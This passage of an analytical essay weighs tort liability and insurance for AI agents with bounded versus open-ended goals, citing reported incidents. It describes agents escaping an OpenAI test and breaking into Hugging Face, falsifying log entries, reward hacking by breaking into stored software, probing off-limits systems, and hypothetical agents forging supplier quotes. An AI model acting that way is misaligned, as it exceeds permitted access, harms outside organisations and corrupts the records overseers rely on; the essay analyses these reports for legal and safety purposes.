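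OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's figures show why the two accounts could differ. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

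A court would have the same trouble, even if it had the agents' full reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A purchasing agent would normally leave a much shorter record, but few suppliers could afford an investigation on that scale.

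The transcripts weren't entirely accurate either. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them, although every case it found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a court would at least have to establish which copy of the log it had.

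METR found no similar interest in falsifying the written reasoning. It suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If developers began to reward or punish models for their written reasoning, that reasoning might become worse evidence.

### What Hugging Face could have proved

Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would not have required malice.

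The written goal would mostly have helped OpenAI in court. Each task had a defined scope, a sufficient level of success and a stopping point, so the agents were bounded as far as their written tasks went. The instructions made clear that the agents should use only the specified weakness, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Hugging Face would therefore have found it hard to argue that anyone had told the agents to do whatever it took.

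It could have argued that the stopping point was useless to an agent with an impossible task. The tasks included 22% that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An agent with a bounded goal therefore needs a way to stop without succeeding. If three of the manufacturer's 400 invoices have no purchase order, an agent that can flag them will finish, while one that has to match every invoice may keep looking or invent a match.

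Hugging Face would have had much better evidence about the containment:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, and advised that it didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed the tests two days later.

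Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. A jury could well conclude that OpenAI should have foreseen another escape. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. But it accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier.

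OpenAI's later experiments might also help to show that a precaution existed. In preliminary tests, models were less likely to break into other systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. But OpenAI could argue that this precaution would have defeated the purpose of the original test, which was to find out what the models could do without such restraints. Stronger isolation would still have allowed OpenAI to find that out.

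OpenAI published unusually direct evidence about learned behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed off-limits systems more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Hugging Face could have used this evidence to argue that OpenAI had trained the model carelessly.

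But outsiders know about this only because OpenAI looked for it and published what it found. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some training details from METR's report. METR also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. A court could order a developer to allow this, but a claimant would first have to persuade the judge that it was worth the cost and the risk to trade secrets.

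### Tests that developers say they misconfigured

Other developers' agents have also escaped from tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

A developer that blames a misconfigured test is saying that the agent had access it shouldn't have had. This explanation may protect the model's reputation, but it makes a negligence claim easier, because configuration files are simple to check and a wrong setting looks like ordinary carelessness.

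The explanation also doesn't establish what the model had learned. A claimant would want to know whether the agent mistook a real company for part of the test, or noticed that it was real and carried on. If the agent couldn't tell, correct settings would probably have prevented the harm, but different training might not have. In the OpenAI case, many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face even though they wrote that it was outside their task, so better containment would have left a dangerous tendency in place.

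### Inferring fault from how a system works

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way for courts to use evidence about the system itself. The law usually asks what a person intended, what they could foresee and whether they took enough care. But the people behind an AI system may claim that its autonomy broke the link between their choices and the harm. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine three characteristics of the system as evidence about those people:

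- *Goal-directedness* stands in for intent. Courts would look for it in reward functions, which score a system's behaviour in training, and in the examples developers use to adapt a model.
- *Predictive processing*, the system's ability to anticipate what its actions will lead to, stands in for foresight.
- *Safety architecture*, meaning its safeguards and other design choices, stands in for the standard of care.

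A diagram of causes would then connect the system's actions to its developers, deployers and users, so that the court could divide the blame.

This framework gives the goal more weight than ordinary negligence law does. A reward function designed to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A broader goal, such as maximising user engagement "at all costs", could be evidence of recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content. By the same reasoning, a supplier could argue that the manufacturer was careless to give its agent the goal "reduce our supplier costs" if it could foresee that the agent would lie.

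Reading the scoring rules works best for a system with one explicit objective. OpenAI rewarded agents for completing tasks, and some completed them by breaking into computer systems. Nothing in its account suggests that it meant to reward break-ins. A court that read only the scoring rules might have missed the problem, and would have needed records of how the model earned its rewards.

The foreseeability test may also be too broad. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer can't plead ignorance of risks described in its model's training data or identified in its logs. But training data drawn from much of the internet describes almost every kind of harm, so nearly any harm could count as foreseeable. They leave it to courts to set the limits.

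### Classifying each step in the log

*Acting with AI* tries to avoid questions about hidden motives by asking four questions about the harmful step, each of which a court could check in the log:

1. Had a person given the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool use connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
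4. Was the step high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to what he wanted, so the court would treat it as an unauthorised step in a shared plan. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. The man might share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent act at its own discretion.

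A forged quote from the supplier-cost agent would fall into the same category, because almost anything that saves money connects to "reduce our supplier costs". If the invoice agent forged the same quote, no sensible chain would connect the forgery to reconciling 400 invoices. The court would classify it as drift, and under the framework liability would move from the user to the developer. A bounded instruction would protect the manufacturer by making it obvious that the agent had departed from its task. The benefit may be small, though, because under the framework the user of an open-ended agent sometimes escapes liability too.

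The answer to the second question still depends partly on the agent's motives. The log includes the agent's written reasoning, and METR found that many agents had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Some also took risks that could only benefit other agents. A court could reasonably see the attack as either a means to the assigned task or a new goal.

The paper's proposed standard for developers doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so an agent told to keep cutting costs indefinitely could meet it. Under the standard, a "reasonable agent" would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, display its uncertainty and sources, check periodically that it was still doing what the user wanted, and keep reliable logs.

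### Limits that leave records

A record of a bounded instruction proves less than a record of permissions or approvals. If the manufacturer capped its agent's spending at $10,000, the settings and bank records can show that the cap worked. A signed approval shows that a person had the chance to stop a contract. An instruction to reconcile 400 invoices shows only what somebody asked the agent to do, and the OpenAI agents ignored instructions that were just as clear.

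Negligence law therefore gives companies a reason to spend their safety budgets on limits they can prove were in force. The National Law Review advises companies to treat documents about safeguards, monitoring and testing as future trial exhibits. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, which would make good logs even more valuable.

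This can lead a company to choose the wrong limit. In the invented example, requiring the purchasing manager to approve every contract reduced the open-ended agent's expected harm to $25,000 a year and its value to $170,000. Suppose the manager soon stops reading the contracts, so the expected harm is really $45,000. Society then gains $125,000 from the agent with approvals. It would gain $140,000 from the fixed task, which is worth $160,000 and has an expected harm of $20,000. But if a court accepts a complete set of approvals as proof of due care, the manufacturer keeps $170,000 with approvals and only $160,000 with the fixed task, so it chooses approvals.

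A thorough lawyer might find in the log that the manager had approved each contract within four seconds. The manufacturer would then look careless, and its records would have helped the supplier. Negligence law corrects the mistake only if the log includes such details and someone checks them.

Under strict liability, the manufacturer would net $125,000 with the approved agent and $140,000 with the fixed task, so it would choose the fixed task. No court would have to read the instruction, interpret the agent's reasoning or decide whether the approvals were genuine. Under the same rule, Hugging Face would have had to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and how much damage they did. American courts would probably need new legislation to apply such a rule, because the harm wasn't physical.

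Even under strict liability, a victim needs some records to know whom to sue. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI told it four days later, after investigating suspicious activity in its own systems. A company that kept poor logs, or chose to say nothing, might never have been identified.

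## Whether insurers can price the difference

An insurer can set prices from the average cost of claims, whereas a court has to decide what one agent did and who was at fault. If open-ended agents lead to more expensive claims than bounded ones, an insurer can charge more to cover them without knowing why any particular agent lied to a supplier. But it needs evidence of the difference, from past claims or from tests, and a way to check which kind of agent a customer is running.

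### How much evidence an insurer would need

In the invented example, an open-ended purchasing agent has a 3% chance each year of wronging a supplier, and a fixed-task agent has a 1% chance. If every wrong led to a claim, an insurer would need a year of records from about 770 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would expect about 23 claims from the companies with open-ended agents and 8 from those with fixed-task agents. If only one wrong in ten led to a claim, because suppliers rarely found out, the insurer would need about 7,800 companies of each kind.

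This comparison assumes that the two groups of companies differ only in their agents' goals. But companies that set open-ended goals probably also grant wider permissions, since an agent that can only read the ledger won't save them much. To separate the two effects, the insurer would have to compare agents with the same permissions, which requires data from even more companies. If permissions predict claims nearly as well as goals do and are easier to check, the insurer may set premiums by permissions and ignore goals.

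The technology also changes faster than the records accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a year of claims describes agents that many companies have already replaced. In their data, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data behind the index are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the largest losses seem to have grown. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer that relied on records from 2023 might have expected too many claims and set aside too little for each.

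Tests could avoid some of these problems. An insurer could take one agent, keep its model and permissions fixed, and run it through simulated work with a bounded instruction and then an open-ended one. It could repeat the test for every new model. Trout and colleagues recommend realistic tests in general, though they don't propose this particular comparison.

The results would depend on how realistic the simulation was, since OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggest that the software and instructions around a model can greatly change how it behaves. A simulation of "reduce our supplier costs" would also need to include convincing suppliers and run for a long time. It would measure how often the agent lies, but the insurer's costs depend on how often a supplier notices, sues and wins.

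Even with good evidence, the insurer would have to verify the agent's goal, which a manager can change after buying the policy. A limit enforced in code, such as a maximum number of steps, is much easier to check. Insurers are therefore more likely to reward a stopping point the developer has built in than one that exists only in an instruction.

### Silent coverage and exclusions in late 2026

Most insurers aren't yet collecting the evidence they would need. Silent coverage is spread over several kinds of policy, including cyber, professional liability and general liability. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer's managers therefore can't see how much AI risk they hold or which claims involve AI. Underwriters may also be too relaxed about AI risk. In one survey of the Lloyd's market in London, nearly half of underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but in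 a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion from the Insurance Services Office to general liability policies. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80% of such exclusions.

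Trout and colleagues note that the standard definition doesn't separate systems that answer a question and wait from agents that plan and act. The exclusion therefore applies to both of the manufacturer's agents, whatever their goals and permissions, because both run on a language model that produces text.

Cyber insurers have been more reluctant to exclude AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) draws on interviews with eight executives and with analysts. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked companies. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, and insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI led to it.

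Most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as somebody gaining access without permission. But an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Reuters gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to fix weaknesses, but that exploits one and exposes confidential data. In such a case, there may be no hacker and no unauthorised access at the outset.

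Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply to events in which a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. Another concerns costly decisions that an agent makes by itself while working as designed, which some insurers may classify as outside cyber cover. The second exclusion could affect open-ended agents more. An agent working to lower supplier costs is working as designed when it moves an order to an unreliable factory, and it makes many such decisions, while an agent that only matches invoices makes few. But the exclusion would depend on who made the decision, not on whether the agent's goal had an end point.

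A few insurers sell *affirmative coverage*, which explicitly includes AI losses. Armilla, Munich Re's AiSure and AXA XL cover risks such as hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and models that perform worse than expected. Trout and colleagues describe the early products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. The standalone policies pay up to $50 million, but the largest companies would want ten to a hundred times as much.

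These risks are mostly ways a model can fail. A supplier-cost agent that harms suppliers by pursuing its goal too well hasn't necessarily hallucinated or underperformed, so the harm may fall outside this kind of cover. If it does, the insurer has no reason to charge extra for the goal.

### How an exclusion affects the choice of goal

Suppose the manufacturer is liable for all the harm its agent does. The fixed task is worth $160,000 a year and causes $20,000 of harm, while the open-ended goal is worth $180,000 and causes $60,000. If a general liability policy covers both without naming either, and its premium doesn't depend on either, the manufacturer nets $160,000 from the fixed task or $180,000 from the open-ended goal, so it chooses the open-ended goal.

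Now suppose the insurer excludes generative AI. The manufacturer pays the damages itself, so it nets 140 from the fixed task and 120 from the open-ended goal, and chooses the fixed task. A blanket exclusion can therefore encourage bounded agents more than silent coverage does, because the manufacturer can no longer pass the extra cost of the open-ended goal on to the insurer.

But that preference comes entirely from tort law. The exclusion doesn't add to it, because narrowing the goal doesn't restore any cover. If the manufacturer expects to pay for less than half of the harm, it returns to the open-ended goal, as it would with no insurance market. A manufacturer that mainly fears a ruinous claim may give up both agents and return to conventional software, because the exclusion leaves it as exposed with the invoice agent as with the supplier-cost agent.

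Trout and colleagues favour a narrower exclusion, for losses caused by a fault in the underlying model rather than by the way a company set up its agent. This exclusion could even favour open-ended goals. If an invoice agent forges a receipt, the fault clearly lies in the model, and the insurer could refuse to pay. If a supplier-cost agent forges a quote, the manufacturer can argue that its own broad instruction contributed, so the policy should cover the loss. Trout and colleagues accept that it will often be impossible to tell the two causes apart without detailed logs.

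### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to set prices without waiting for claims. They would insure single jobs and estimate the risk of each from its *trace*, the record of the tools the agent used and the messages it sent. The estimate takes three steps:

1. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting.
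2. It scores the action on five measures: how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it happened, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.
3. It combines the scores with the customer's assets, the type of task and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim.

Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk. Reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.8, completing a payment 0.9 and permanently deleting something 1. The score for the whole job gives 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the average of the riskiest fifth, so one dangerous step can outweigh many safe ones. The expected claim is then

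*L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

Here *p* is the probability of a loss, *v* is how clearly the agent caused it, and *ρ* is the share the customer agrees to bear. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the customer pays), and *C* is the policy limit. *E* denotes the average over possible loss sizes.

In one worked example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and updates a live database. Most of its ten actions only read or check something, but one overwrites customer records without a trial run. The method gives a 22% chance of a $29,200 loss, or an expected loss of $6,453. With an extra charge for especially bad outcomes, the premium is $12,324. Few companies would pay that for one fix, but a company can use the same scores to stop the agent just before it overwrites the records and ask a person to check.

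Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. A single price for all users of a product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on traces differed by $569. They also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. Reviewing a job only when the review was likely to save more than it cost reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. About 19% of jobs needed intervention. Accurate prices without intervention didn't reduce the losses.

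The pricing result is weaker than it looks. In the simulation, Xu and colleagues generated each trace's risk scores from the true probability of failure plus random noise, so a method that uses those scores was bound to do well. On 5,000 real traces, the scores predicted failure only modestly, with a result of 0.637 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The losses for the real traces are also estimates from the method's own rules. An expert checked 300 of the labels and left 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues accept that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. They don't present the results as final insurance rates.

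The method records what an agent does but not its goal. The closest it comes is recording the type of task, and both of the manufacturer's agents could count as "financial". An honest email to a supplier and a forged quote would each score 0.8 for irreversibility, and none of the other four measures depends on whether a message is true.

A goal's structure affects whether the method works at all. Xu and colleagues would insure only agents in a "defined role", with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable past records. They prove that the number of past jobs an insurer needs grows with the number of features in a trace, which depends partly on the maximum length of a job. Reconciling 400 invoices has a maximum length, but cutting supplier costs has one only if the insurer divides the work into weeks or months. They say their method isn't suitable for open-ended exploration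 or for agents that create new goals while running.

An insurer that followed this advice might refuse to cover some open-ended agents, and a refusal could influence a manager more than a higher premium would. But the supplier-cost agent might still qualify, because "purchasing, with access to email and the contract software" sounds like a defined role even though it doesn't specify when the agent should stop.

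### One cause and many claims

Insurance normally works because policyholders' losses are largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 manufacturers, and each has a 1% chance a year of owing $2 million. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $20 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500. Now suppose the only risk is a faulty model update, which has a 1% chance each year of making all 1,000 manufacturers owe $2 million at once. The expected cost is still $20 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $2 billion. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the new customers would claim in the same year.

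This is accumulation risk, and Trout and colleagues identify several sources of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the market for the models that companies build on, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. In 2025 OpenAI made a widely used model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become sycophantic. A similar change might make thousands of purchasing agents too willing to accept suppliers' prices on the same day. Attackers might also exploit a weakness common to all models, for example with a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

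Agents can also cause losses together without any shared fault. They might fail to coordinate, work against each other or collude. If many manufacturers' agents noticed that a supplier was losing customers and moved their own orders elsewhere, they could ruin a sound business, much as a run by depositors can ruin a bank. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study such group failures full-time.

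The danger is smaller because most developers keep a backup model from another company and frequent updates remove many weaknesses before anybody exploits them. So far nobody has reported a catastrophic loss of this kind. Insurers currently protect themselves with exclusions and low limits, which also restrict the cover honest buyers can get.

If both of the manufacturer's agents run on the same model, the extra charge for a shared fault should be about the same for each, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. The charge for group failures should differ, because an agent that only checks a list hardly interacts with other companies' agents.

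A change in the law could also make unbounded agents riskier to insure than bounded ones. Trout and colleagues count court rulings as a source of accumulation risk, since one decision can make many policyholders liable at once. Unexpected legal changes helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. If an appeal court held that it was careless to give a purchasing agent a goal with no limits, claims against every company with such an agent would immediately become stronger, while companies with bounded agents would be largely unaffected. A cautious insurer could charge for that possibility now, without any record of claims.

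### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because it also covers a technology that changes quickly and has few reliable loss records. Whether it has made companies more secure is disputed.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that insurance reduces harm. It can encourage crime, since attackers can demand more from a company they know is insured against ransom payments. Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), who studied the lessons of cybersecurity for AI, found that insurers supply lawyers who help companies keep damaging findings about an attack out of court. That lowers the company's liability but makes it harder for others to learn from the attack.

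Trout and colleagues reply with figures on *loss ratios*, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims and related legal costs. Among the twenty largest American cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quarter of groups consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and 29% below on average over several years. When ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, so careful selection, required security measures and advice must also have reduced claims.

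The low loss ratios of the best-performing quarter of insurers are weak evidence that insurance made anybody safer. An insurer that turns away badly protected companies will have a low loss ratio, but those companies remain as vulnerable as before unless they improve their protection to get cover. The insurers are also grouped by their results, so the top quarter of them in any year includes some that were just lucky.

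A survey of German businesses, which offers more direct evidence on harm, found that losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The slower rise is consistent with insurers improving security, but companies that buy cyber insurance may be better managed to begin with.

The history also shows how competition can weaken an insurer's demands. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have spread *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity at login, much earlier if they had agreed on minimum requirements. When insurers compete hard for customers, one that insists on extra precautions can lose business to one that doesn't. A requirement that agents have a stopping point would face the same pressure. It would also be harder to enforce, because an insurer can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication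 but may have to argue about whether a goal is too broad.

### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an earlier article by *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, tries to explain why insurance makes some industries safer and not others. An insured company has less reason to avoid losses, an effect known as *moral hazard*. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for this effect.

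If companies already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. Trout lists reasons why they might not, including too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, pressure to beat competitors and overconfidence about rare disasters. A manufacturer that wants quick savings from its purchasing agent may well be overconfident about what the agent will do.

The insurer also needs a reason to make the effort, and the manufacturer gives it little. Insurers do much more to prevent losses for large commercial customers than for small ones, because the work costs too much to justify on a small policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention, and the manufacturer's limit in the earlier example was $5 million.

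The effect of insurance also depends on the size and frequency of losses. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces catastrophic accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but has little effect on small, frequent pollution or even increases it. An agent that occasionally cheats a supplier looks more like small, frequent pollution.

Trout also finds that insurance works better when liability is strict and clear. Under negligence, an insurer can sometimes save more by improving a company's legal defence than by making the company safer. The manufacturer, for example, could document that somebody approved every contract without changing the agent's goal.

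Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and *mutuals*, which their policyholders own, do especially well. Some evidence suggests that monitoring also reduces risk. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. Monitoring how a company uses its agents could have a similar effect, at least for companies willing to share the data.

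The condition most relevant to open-ended goals is whether insurers can foresee the kind of loss. Trout concludes that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they have thought of them, as with nuclear accidents, but badly when nobody has imagined them. Insurers were unprepared for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, and cover then became scarce or expensive. An agent that chooses its own steps is more likely than an invoice agent to do something that no underwriter has anticipated.

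The premium for an open-ended agent may therefore be too high at some times and too low at others. Trout notes that insurers often price a new risk cautiously, but competition can lead them to charge too little to win customers and collect data. If that happens with AI agents, managers will see little difference between quotes for bounded and open-ended agents while deciding how to use the technology. After the first very large loss, insurers may withdraw cover from all agents, as some already have, before they learn which goals were responsible.

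## Deployers and developers who cannot pay

A company whose insurer withdraws cover has to pay damages out of its own assets. If those assets fall short, its victims go partly unpaid. The company also has less reason to be careful beforehand, because damages beyond what it can pay cost it nothing extra.

### Damages above a company's assets

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have. They will therefore take too little care and be too willing to start dangerous activities. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant, even though an accident could cost other people billions.

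A small manufacturer is in the same position. In the invented example, a strictly liable manufacturer that could pay the full $2 million for wronging a supplier chose the fixed task. A manufacturer with only $500,000 chooses the open-ended goal. It expects to pay $15,000 a year with that goal (a 3% chance of a wrong) and $5,000 with the fixed task (a 1% chance), so it nets $165,000 with the open-ended goal and $155,000 with the fixed task. It would prefer the fixed task only if it had more than $1 million. With more than about $570,000, though, it would rather have its purchasing manager approve every contract than let the agent sign freely.

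A rich company can deliberately put itself in this position by setting up a purchasing subsidiary with $300,000 and having it run the agent. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that making a second party liable improves care most when that party can observe how careful the first one is. A parent can easily find out what its subsidiary has told an agent to do, but a bank that lends to the subsidiary probably can't.

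The problem is worse for people who use *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run on their own computer. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers nobody can find, and these users may be both. Somebody with $50,000 whom victims can identify one time in ten would expect to pay $150 a year in damages for the open-ended goal and $50 for the fixed task, and a $100 difference is unlikely to change which one they choose.

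### A developer that could cause a catastrophe

Large developers have far more money, but their models might also do far more harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose between three safety regimes, which differ in cost and in how far they reduce the risk of catastrophe from 2%. He gives no totals, so the table's totals are calculated from his figures, in millions of dollars. They assume strict liability, under which the developer loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens.

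| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Developer's expected damages | Developer's total | Expected harm | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The developer minimises its own cost by choosing the basic regime, which costs it $60 million in all. The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but it costs the developer $205 million. The developer would prefer the comprehensive regime once it had more than $37.5 billion to lose, which is far less than $200 billion.

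Trout asked which developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay by raising money, if the disaster didn't scare investors off. His figures are from mid-2025, and the largest startups have grown a great deal since.

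Trout also doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem. The standard model counts only what a company owns now, but a bankrupt company's owners would also lose its future profits. If Ramakrishnan's developer had assets of $5 billion but was worth $40 billion to its owners, they might have enough at stake to choose the comprehensive regime. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much as a lack of assets does.

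### Negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers who cannot pay for the harm they cause a better incentive than strict liability does. In a simplified example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release its model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the developer would then keep its assets even if the disaster happened.

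Shavell's 1986 model supports this up to a point. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care is not liable, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes an accident less likely. Companies therefore start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence. In the purchasing example, if a court would find the open-ended goal careless and award the supplier its full loss, the manufacturer would choose the fixed task if it had more than about $667,000, compared with $1 million under strict liability. With less than about $667,000, it would choose the open-ended goal under either rule.

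Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would give the developer in his three-regime example a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes, depending on how well courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced regime. With the basic regime, the developer's total cost is $60 million. If the advanced regime guaranteed that no court would find the developer negligent, its total cost would be $50 million, so it would switch. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million even if the developer never pays damages, so the developer wouldn't adopt it.

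Whether the developer switches to the advanced regime also depends on what it expects a jury to decide. If there is a chance *q* that a jury would find it negligent even with the advanced regime, the total for that regime is 50 + 25*q*, which is below the basic regime's 60 only if *q* is less than 40%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that a jury would excuse the basic regime, the total for the basic regime falls to 55, and *q* has to be less than 20%.

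A court that applied Hand's test accurately would find the advanced regime negligent, because moving to the comprehensive one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. A developer that expected this would go back to the basic regime, since it would be negligent with either and the basic one is cheaper. It chooses the advanced regime only if it expects the jury to require less than Hand's test does. If courts judged negligence accurately, the developer would choose the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $30 billion at stake. That is less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability, but six times what this developer has.

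Shavell's 1986 result also assumes that care takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as safety testing does, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. The kind of cost matters partly because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money to its victims anyway, so spending it on safety costs the company slightly less. Shavell noted in 2005 that this effect is less important when accidents are unlikely. At the risks in Ramakrishnan's example, the effect is worth well under $1 million to the developer, so it hardly affects the comparison.

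Negligence therefore has an advantage when companies can pay for a good part of the harm, but not when they can pay for very little. It helps somewhat with the medium-sized manufacturer but not with the downloader who has $50,000.

### Indemnities and liability caps

A developer and a deployer can also divide the cost by contract. An *indemnity* is a promise to reimburse somebody for what they have to pay others. A *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other. Sellers of business software often cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid over a recent period, such as a year. These terms don't bind the supplier, which can still sue either company.

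A supplier might win $2 million from the developer because the agent forged a quote. If the manufacturer has promised to indemnify the developer, the manufacturer must cover that amount. Because the manufacturer chose the agent's goal, this gives it a reason to choose a bounded one. But if the manufacturer has only $500,000, the developer must pay the remaining $1.5 million. A developer that expected this might ask customers for proof of insurance before selling them an open-ended agent, or offer small customers only agents with a stopping point.

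The developer can instead indemnify the manufacturer against any claims. The manufacturer then keeps $180,000 with the open-ended goal and $160,000 with the fixed task, so it has no reason to choose the fixed task. The developer could avoid this by covering only certain tasks, such as matching invoices, so that the manufacturer would lose its protection if it gave the agent a broader goal. This would reward bounded agents more directly than most of the legal rules do, but the developer would have to define the tasks clearly.

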